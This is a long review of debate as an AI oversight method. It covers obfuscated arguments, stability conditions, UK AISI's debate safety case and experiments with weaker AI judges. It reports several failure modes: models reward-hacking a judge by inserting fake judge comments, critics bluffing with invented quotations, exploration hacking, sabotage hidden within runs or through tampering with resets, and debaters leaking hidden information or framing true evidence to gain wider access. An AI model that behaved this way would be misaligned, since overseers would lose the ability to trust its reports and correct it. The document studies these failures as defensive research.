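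The guarantee applies to models that have trained until the proponent does as well as it can against a critic that always gives its best response. If nearly all questions have stable arguments, and the proponent can answer every subclaim in them, its final answers are correct with probability above 1 − 4ε, or more than 96% for ε = 1%. Without stability, the protocol still doesn't reward lying, but it may not reward honesty either. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. For proposed actions, the protocol discourages false approvals even when arguments are unstable, but an honest proponent with only an unstable argument may have to abstain or lose.

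The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any single proposal may be unsound. The proven bound on the critic's computation contains a factor of 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 1,024 for five subclaims and more than a trillion for 20. The two debaters also need the same knowledge. In the discussion under the post, Irving agreed that if the proponent is a stronger or very different model, it could build arguments the critic can't defend against. For instance, an agent that had planted the billing error itself would know which blocks were safe to bet on.

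Barnes wrote there that the mathematics was impressive but that the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. Any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right, fails the stability condition. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested that the result should still change most people's minds, since obfuscation could now only stop honest arguments from winning. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

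How often the problem would come up is also uncertain. Barnes thought it plausible that obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims, and that the honest debaters in the early experiments could have used more independent lines of evidence. Irving said that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. The problem matters in practice because the UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes a solution to obfuscated arguments one of the conditions for relying on debate.

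### A cost that depends on the argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the bets with simpler rules. The proponent splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random for the next round, and the judge decides the last subclaim. The critic only has to work out how the conclusion depends on the subclaims and set the odds of its random pick to match, so it doesn't need to know which ones are false.

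Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the claim is false, but the proponent says that 66 support it. At most 49 can, so the proponent is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, and checking one at random exposes a lie about a quarter of the time. If the proponent says that 50 support it, a single false one is enough to overturn the conclusion, and a random check may find it only one time in 50. Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how hard it is to find a lie this way. It is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. For a claim that needs all of its n subclaims to be true, it is n.

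If ρ stays below a fixed limit in each of d rounds, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of the three levels, the argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom, and the judge would need to decide about 190 of them.

Under these rules, honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In the 2025 protocol, the critic's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on the proponent's strategy. The new guarantee also holds for every individual claim, which is necessary for checking a single action. But it covers the same class of problems, so it still excludes long arguments in which every step must be right.

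Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better. The number of questions, including those the critic answers itself by predicting human judgments, must grow in proportion to ρ^d. This bound applies to each argument separately, which is why they call their protocol instance-optimal. A designer who wants a debate that needs fewer questions must therefore find a less sensitive argument or know something about how people judge beyond their answers.

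The proofs assume that the judge's final answers are correct, and repeating the debate makes this assumption more important. One loss in 190 debates is enough to block a proposal. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, and its errors were independent, an honest proponent would win all 190 debates only about 15% of the time. The operator could allow a few losses, but a dishonest proponent might lose only 1.6% of its debates, so it would take many more than 190 debates to distinguish it from an honest one.

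### Learning what the judge will accept

All these protocols assume that the debaters can predict human judgments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its debaters debate a series of yes-or-no questions before a judge whose standard they don't know. After each debate they see the verdict but never the correct answer, and they must work out the standard from the verdicts. An agent that proposes changes to a company's servers is in a similar position if it doesn't know how much disruption the reviewers will accept.

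Competition can hinder this learning. Lechner and colleagues constructed a case in which debaters who compete get up to half of the questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake in total. The critic's reward can also cause mistakes. A critic that tries only to limit its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer one strategy over another, because it loses every debate in which the proponent is right and argues well. In one example, this can lead to wrong answers on at least a quarter of the questions on average. If only the losses that the critic could have avoided count against it, the average falls to at most 1.5 mistakes in total, however many questions there are.

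A few wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes. In another example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is right, but at least 150 if an average of 100 verdicts are wrong. More generally, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the number of mistakes the debaters would have made anyway. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, it grows roughly with the sum of those two numbers instead.

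These are worst cases, constructed to show what can go wrong. Relying on cooperation also means assuming that the proponent is trying to give the right answer, when the main reason for having a critic is that the proponent may not be. The results support choosing the critic's reward carefully and keeping the judge's errors rare more than they support giving up opposition.

### Which proposals are likely to be stable

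Nobody has sorted the actions of real agents by stability, so the examples here are inferences from the definition. An action probably has a stable argument if several independent observations support it and no single one is decisive. Undoing the slow software release fits this description. Locking an account after dozens of suspicious log-ins might also fit, as might restarting a program whose memory use has climbed for a week.

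The argument is probably unstable if the action is safe only when nothing is wrong. Examples include deleting data and publishing a file that must not contain any passwords. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, in which every passage has to be correct. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained enormous power in New York by placing a few key phrases in laws he drafted, which legislators passed without realising what the phrases did. Large software changes may be the most common case for AI agents. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a change that puts all the code for a task into one giant function, which is probably full of bugs that even its author may not know how to find.

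An unstable argument can still be safe to debate if it is short enough. The argument for deleting 1,024 storage volumes depended on every one of them, but the critic could check them all and lead the judge to volume 700. Debate is unsafe when the argument is both unstable and too long for the critic to recheck.

Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgments more robust by rephrasing the question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should reduce careless mistakes, but it won't help if everyone consults the same outdated record. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge can tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

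It may be easier to change the proposal. If the agent splits a large change into batches, a fault in the first may come to light before it starts the second, though somebody still has to check the same number of steps. Making the action reversible could help more. If the company can return to its old billing program and correct any wrong charges within a month, the judge only has to be sure that somebody will notice a wrong bill in time, not that all 10,000 steps are right. Many customers and accountants will have a chance to notice, but they could all miss an error that affects only a few bills.

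## The safety argument from accurate verdicts to acceptable actions

The value of a low error rate also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this question in 2025 when they sketched a safety case for an AI system that learns through debate. In a safety case, a developer lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where it is going to be used. The main claim, for instance that an agent won't cause unacceptable harm, rests on narrower claims, each ultimately supported by evidence such as a proof, a test result or an expert assessment. A safety case can also include defeaters, which are statements that would undermine a piece of evidence if they were true.

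The safety argument is only a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The researchers wanted to find out what a developer would have to show, and left some of the evidence boxes blank.

### The imagined research agent

UK AISI imagined a language model that is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside the company that built it. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, and it can use the machines in any way for perhaps 12 hours before returning something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The questions are technical and exclude value judgements. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or deliberately misleading experiments.

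The model first trains on prover-estimator debate, in which the critic gives probabilities and the proponent bets against them. Once the model is in use, debates continue over every answer and action, on questions such as "is this the right next action for answering this research question?", and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results. These debates score actions for later training but don't block them, so the model can still take a bad action inside the data centre. But a copy of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

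Requiring a paper to pass several debates makes the gate stricter for false and sound papers alike. Suppose a single debate passes 10% of false papers and 95% of sound ones. If errors are independent, requiring three passes lets through only 0.1% of false papers but rejects 14% of sound ones. If a false paper exploits a weakness that the judge shows every time, three debates are no better than one at catching it.

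### From training to a low error rate

The first of the sketch's four main claims is that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could expect to do better by playing differently. UK AISI would support this with a proof that such debaters can exist with realistic computing power, and with signs that further training brings little improvement. But progress could also stall because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A critic might, for example, never raise a type of objection it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed test keeps the proponent fixed and trains the critic further. If the proponent's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. The researchers call the lack of robust guarantees here a major gap.

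The second claim is that debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε'. People can't check this directly when they don't know the answers, so UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a simulated human judge decide each one. Running this procedure would take far too many resources. The claim holds if debate gives the same answers as the procedure and those answers are true, even after small errors.

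Obfuscated arguments threaten the first condition, because they contain a flaw that the full procedure would expose but neither debater can find. The second condition can fail even with unlimited computation. Some true conclusions have no step-by-step argument, and a proponent can use a term in two senses. In an argument for deleting a database, "backed up" might mean "copied somewhere" in one branch and "ready to restore" in another, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch won't notice the switch. Cross-examination guards against such switches, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

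The third claim is that the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, once the model is in use. Continued retraining supports this claim because it should correct the model if its new work differs from its training or if it behaved well only during training.

### Ten mistakes a day

The fourth claim is that a system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome. This claim matters most for actions, and it depends more on the setting than on the debate.

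Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and the debates end in the wrong verdict on 0.1% of them, or ten a day. If each error costs $50 to undo, the company loses $500 a day, which it may well accept. If a single error could destroy the only copy of its customers' records, ten a day is far too many. In the worst case, where every error is a catastrophe, keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1% would require an error rate below about one in 365 million.

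UK AISI calls a setting low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost. Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions before the next retraining. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss over T decisions is then at most roughly proportional to

ρk√T + ρε'T.

The first term is the cost of correcting the model as it goes along, and it only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples. The second term comes from errors in the training signal. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and no amount of retraining removes it. In the example it amounts to 10ρ a day, which is a useful figure if ρ is $50 but not if ρ is the value of the whole company.

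Since nobody can tell in advance which errors will slip through, the researchers assume that each does as much damage as possible. They then argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions within one run, and that the agent can't get that many past the debates. The result is very sensitive to Z. If a run has 10,000 actions and errors are independent, 20 or more errors occur in about 0.35% of runs, and 30 or more in about one run in four million. With one run a day, errors would reach Z about every ten months if Z is 20 and about every 11,000 years if Z is 30.

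A saboteur's errors would not be independent, though. An agent that works honestly for 99 runs and takes 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth has the same average error rate of 0.1%. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, not just on average across many. UK AISI's argument also requires the runs to be isolated from one another, but UK AISI admits that a model might interfere with the resets, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model. Retraining could also make the agent more capable and so reduce Z. A series of papers could mislead people over time through statements that are all technically true.

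*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026), a work in progress, reports an early test of debate against this kind of sabotage, using a benchmark of genuine and subtly sabotaged research code. Debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge. Splitting the search among many agents, each looking for one possible kind of sabotage, did somewhat better than the lone judge, but the difference was within the noise.

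A judge who checks proposals before execution can also have a low overall error rate while approving every harmful one. If five of the 10,000 daily proposals are harmful, a judge who approves everything is wrong only 0.05% of the time, half the rate in the example. The error limit would have to apply separately to harmful proposals, and an operator seldom knows how many there are.

UK AISI suggests that debating candidate actions before the agent takes them might extend the argument to high-stakes settings. This might keep the error rate under control without waiting for harm to occur and then retraining. But the researchers expect it to only partly repair the fourth claim, because a harmful action that wins its debate still goes ahead. They also think it plausible that people make fewer errors when the consequences are severe, but offer no evidence.

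They also leave open how far honest answers lead to acceptable actions, since a debate can reach an accurate verdict on a question that is too narrow.

### Proposals that get no answer

According to UK AISI, prover-estimator debate returns no answer when the proponent's argument is unstable, meaning that small errors in the estimates could change the conclusion. This protects the system from acting on false answers, but it makes the protocol useful only for stable questions. UK AISI didn't yet know how to show that most questions would be stable, and it left that part of its argument blank.

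If 5% of the 10,000 daily proposals got no answer, the default would apply to 500 of them. Escalating them all, at five minutes each, would take about 42 hours of human review a day. Allowing them would remove the protection. Blocking them preserves it as long as doing nothing is safe, but sometimes it isn't. If the agent proposes to disconnect a server that an intruder is using, blocking the proposal leaves the intruder connected.

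The researchers hope to find ways to convert unstable computations into stable ones, or to design protocols whose goal is only honesty rather than a correct answer every time. Until then, a developer could satisfy the safety claim with a system that rarely answers.

### A judge who is wrong in a predictable way

Random mistakes by a judge should cancel out over many training debates, but predictable ones don't, because the debaters can learn to rely on them. Suppose people who review server changes trust the message "backup complete", although the software shows it as soon as a backup starts. A proponent that cites the message keeps winning, so training teaches it to do so.

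Irving compared this with Go in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. He had noticed that his own game got worse when he played too many weak opponents.

The guarantee fails here even if the debaters play perfectly. In a forum comment, Irving divided the safety of debate into two questions: whether the unshortened procedure is safe under every small disturbance, and whether training for debate produces one of those disturbed versions. Systematic bias can make the answer to the first question no, regardless of the answer to the second. His example was automated safety research, where people tend to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work.

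In a follow-up post for UK AISI, Irving proposed a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of some known range of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may label at most that fraction of the questions unreliable, and if the debate puts one of them to the judge, the critic can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computation, the proponent can win exactly when it has an argument that holds up even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

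In the server example, the critic marks questions about the backup message and changes the answers to "no". The proponent then loses if it has no other evidence. If it can also show that an engineer restored a file from the backup this morning, it may still win, unless the critic has enough of its allowance left to mark the question about that restore as well.

The critic can also reject correct answers. A commenter under the post pointed out that the questions about any one problem are a tiny share of all possible questions, so the critic might be able to reject the answers to all of them. The same would apply to questions about a single server. In the PocketOS example, the judge's decision depended on one look-up. If the look-up had shown test storage, a critic with this power could have rejected that result and caused a false block. The remedy therefore suits proposals with several separate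 lines of support and works against those that depend on one fact, much as the stability condition does.

The assumption must also specify which questions the fraction covers. Even if people are right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could steer every debate into the other 1%. The judge would then be wrong every time, although the assumption would still be true. Developers can avoid this by measuring errors on the questions that debates produce, which they can observe. But they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

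A full list of unreliable questions would be too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of the critic, which he calls Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject it and then resets Cliff, so that it can't adjust its choices as the debate goes on. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many. However, Cliff must work out a great deal in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

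It is also unclear how to choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare with people's answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The second method finds the strictest setting at which the system still makes progress, but that setting may not be strict enough to be safe.

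### What else a debate can convey

Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a proponent can hide information in its probabilities without losing. They concluded more generally that a correct verdict usually leaves a debater many ways to win, because it can choose which true points to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in. A debater with a second aim can pick whichever winning argument also serves that aim. Their threat model is an agent that pursues a hidden objective while performing acceptably on the official task, without breaking any rule or telling a lie that the judge could catch.

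In their deliberately small example, the secret is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the debate can leak at most one bit. Below that limit, the leak grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the distortion in each probability. Halving the distortion makes it harder to detect, but the debater then needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Limiting the number of rounds therefore reduces how much can leak. Holland and colleagues also propose letting the critic look for small errors that persist over several rounds. This gives the judge more work and restricts only the method of leaking they studied.

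They don't show a language model doing this, and a single leaked bit would rarely matter. How an agent frames true evidence seems the more practical worry for proposed actions. An agent could win approval for a harmless deletion with an accurate argument that also makes the reviewer more willing to give it wider access next week. The transcript could also carry messages between runs that must stay separate for the safety case to hold, if other copies of the agent can read it.

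### How far the argument has come

UK AISI concluded in 2025 that its safety argument was not strong with the techniques then available, though its researchers were optimistic that prover-estimator debate would overcome the problem of obfuscated arguments. By 2026, Irving had left UK AISI for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that the problem of obfuscated arguments still had no good solution, and that no current method of having models supervise themselves as they grow stronger was certain to work at scale. He also did not think experiments could settle the matter yet, because models' back-and-forth arguments lose accuracy and break down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours.

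Irving is still more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI. The two debated scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records Yudkowsky's opening position that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, a better debate protocol would not be enough, because a company would still have to retrain the model on schedule, keep its runs isolated and decline to use it when one of the four claims failed.

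## Experiments with AI judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Other experiments from 2024 gave mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

A judge of proposed actions will often be able to read the command and the reasons for it but be less capable than the models arguing over it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such judges on programming problems and logic puzzles.

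### What a critic adds

In these debates, the proponent writes an answer. The critic, a copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. Both then make two more speeches, and a weaker model rules on whether the answer is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proponent writes and defends its answer unopposed. Here the consultant always defends its own answer, whereas some earlier experiments made it defend answers it didn't believe, which puts consultancy at a disadvantage.

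The programming problems were 976 contest tasks with hidden tests for checking which programs were correct. The puzzles were the 120 in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can look accurate when most answers are right. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and the F1 for correct answers, which is calculated the same way. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is 0.375, the average of 0.75 for correct answers and zero for wrong ones.

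| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | False approvals, consultancy → debate | False blocks, consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
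| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly by reducing false approvals. In the other two, the change in macro-F1 was too small to distinguish from zero.

The percentages for false approvals and false blocks are shares of all verdicts, which makes the judges look safer than they were. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's answers were wrong. Its judge therefore approved about 61% of the wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate. The Opus judge approved about 70% after consultancy and 47% after debate.

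The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, so they put the overall range at 7 to 16 points. They had originally told the judge to be sceptical and to check the program independently, and the judge sometimes invented faults. In one case, both debaters correctly described a program as sound, but the judge rejected it, claiming that an index of −1 would overwrite the last item in a list. The preceding line of code prevented this.

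False blocks didn't rise in any pairing, perhaps because the critic was free to agree. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) also had experts argue only for answers they believed, and the debates beat single-expert baselines on six tasks. But a commenter under *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a post about the work by Elasky and colleagues, objected that a critic who may agree is just part of a more elaborate grader. The commenter wanted tests of adversarial debate, because supervising a model you don't trust requires it. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates weren't adversarial.

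The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because debate makes judges approve less often. That doesn't seem to explain the result, since plain accuracy also rose, by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points in the three pairings that gained. For the larger Qwen pairing, random guessing at the two judges' actual approval rates would produce a difference of only about one point of macro-F1.

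### A better critic and a judge who checks

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues compared the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the answer with the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with that answer. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good. The models in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so being better at checking wasn't enough to make a critic useful.

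The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Claude Opus reviewed transcripts for signs that the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on a new input. The three judges that gained from debate had done so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge's rate was 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it. People may be less prone to this, since human judges corrected themselves through debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

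One of the programming problems asks for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proponent's program accepted any total of at least n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge worked out the minimum again, tried three nodes with a total of three, saw that the total had to be at least five, and rejected the program.

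The gpt-oss judge ignored an equally good objection. The critic pointed out that the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. In its table of checks, the judge credited the program with a special rule for zero that it didn't have, and approved it with 99% confidence. A judge that made this kind of mistake about an action might approve a deletion because of a confirmation step that doesn't exist.

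Even the judges that gained may have followed the critic more than they checked it. Their macro-F1 in debates was within three points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues also found that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had 88% recall when the critic was right but 47% when it was wrong, and they suspect the judge was "likely just rubber stamping". A judge can write out its verification and still adopt the critic's verdict. If judges simply follow the critic, an operator could get about the same accuracy by directly asking the critic, which is the stronger model. The judge is there in case the critic can't be trusted, but these experiments gave the critic no reason to mislead.

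Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how weak the judge is. When the researchers replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the debaters, the advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better than the old one after consultancy but about the same after debate.

Consultancy can also be an easy baseline to beat. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, which brought the total to five gains for debate over consultancy in eight pairings. One of the new gains was for gpt-oss, which scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, which is equivalent to a validator hearing neither side. The proponent's defence had lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only brought it back to about the same level.

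### Whether rebuttals are worth the time

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to macro-F1 in the three code and logic pairings that gained. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of the tasks. For the Opus pairing, stopping after the critic's first statement cut the estimated cost per puzzle from $1.55 to $0.76 and the time from about 25 minutes to 9 minutes. These results suggest limiting checks on actions to one proposal, one critique and one verdict.

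Rebuttals did affect the smallest Qwen judge, changing 104 of its verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection. False approvals rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of verdicts and false blocks fell from 11.4% to 7.5%, so the total number of errors hardly changed. This shift is harmless if both errors are equally serious, but harmful if the proposals are deletions, because wrongly approving a deletion is worse than wrongly blocking one.

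### Training the debaters

The debaters in these experiments were ordinary models given instructions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael had already trained models to win debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. They assigned each debater a side, so it had to argue for a wrong answer half of the time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment at Google DeepMind, which tested whether a critic can stop a model from learning to fool its judge. In this experiment, the proponent writes its own solution and the critic attacks it.

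In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model scores another's answers, and training reinforces the answers that score well. The model being trained may learn to raise its scores without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the problems and didn't change during training. The trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon passed it. The trained model played both proponent and critic, and could reason privately before each statement. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes favoured the proponent, the proponent scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

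They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses:

(AB − CD) ÷ √((A + C)(A + D)(B + C)(B + D))

A is the number of correct answers the judge approves, B the number of wrong answers it rejects, C the number of false approvals and D the number of false blocks.

Without a critic, the judge's scores for the model kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

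With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The proponent's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

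Some of that stability may come from slower learning, because the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proponent's solutions. They also acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point difference by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

Rebuttals helped here when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, often by making up quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Allowing the proponent one reply raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply. With the normal judge, an extra round had no benefit.

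This needn't contradict what Elasky and colleagues found. Their critics weren't trained to win, so there may have been little for a rebuttal to correct. A critic that invents quotations gives the proponent something specific to refute. If an operator uses trained debaters with a weak judge, a limit of one critique may therefore be too strict.

In another test, the researchers told the proponent to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was similar to that in normal runs. They call this a relatively mild test because a model with a misaligned aim of its own may behave differently from one following a prompt.

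### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic in these debates was limited to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its statements kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge preferred longer statements. The proponent's accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to a blog post with the same title as the paper (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026).

Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and took points off critiques that exceeded them. The limits applied only to what the judge could see, so the critic could still reason privately at length. Training was stable at all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate. The proponent's accuracy did not fall, however.

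The limits also cut useful explanation. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weak judge, and a critic that can't explain it will lose to a wrong answer. In a debate over an action, the critic might have room to report that a backup is missing but not to describe how three harmless-looking settings would together delete a backup. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default lead the players to exploit the judge, unless something restrains them. They would like a restraint that doesn't also exclude good arguments.

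One version of the critic's prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded only when the proponent lost. Its best critiques identified steps the proponent had skipped, while others objected to the wording of the problem.

The researchers also struggled to train a critic to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. A critic may therefore identify a harmful proposal and still fail to persuade the judge to reject it.

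Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one by Wells and colleagues (2026), which found more serious exploitation. The proponent got better at competition mathematics, but the critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In four-turn debates, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in the last turn, when the proponent could no longer answer.

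Kenton and colleagues stress that the starting model in that experiment had nearly mastered its problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by restricting its reasoning. The length of the critiques may also have mattered, because that critic could write several hundred words in a turn. Wells and colleagues themselves blame the advantage of speaking last and a reward that never favours honesty in the critic.

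Training depends on differences between scores, so the proponent could improve while the judge got worse. If the judge approves 10% of good solutions and 5% of bad ones, training still favours the good ones. If the same judge were used to check actions, it would block 90% of good proposals.

Google DeepMind's method relies on this difference. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are, and they accept that the critic may lie. After training, they keep only the proponent's first answer. To supervise models already in use, they suggest training them for debate first and then sometimes running full debates to catch bad behaviour. They warn that models which are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

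### Whether the critic needs training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without changing any model. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 a question. They picked the solutions that did best with the judge. Choosing the best of 20 selects more strongly for what the judge favors than choosing the best of two, much as longer training would.

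The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a weaker Qwen model that gave a one-word verdict. When there was no critic, choosing the programming solutions the judge favoured raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Letting the proponent reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

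Gould and colleagues found that picking the most effective critiques made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, debates against a critic that didn't learn did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic must train alongside the proponent. The results may differ because long training gives a proponent time to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, while picking the best of 20 solutions doesn't. Gould and colleagues mention a similar possibility. Their main experiments also used only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small effect.

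One example shows that a one-word judge may check very little. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6. The true average is 5, since the first step always reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more on average. One critic also calculated 6 and could only insist that the formula must fail somewhere, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The judge was right to reject the program, but it did so because of a wrong calculation.

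### From answers to actions

Researchers can check every verdict on mathematics and programming problems because the correct answers are known. Without those answers, Kenton and colleagues would have seen only the judge's scores, which rose while the model was getting worse. Their findings about length, rebuttals and unchecked claims probably carry over to factual disputes about actions, and a judge that can look up the facts may do better. None of these judges could run the program under debate, though running it would have settled the dispute over the input of zero.

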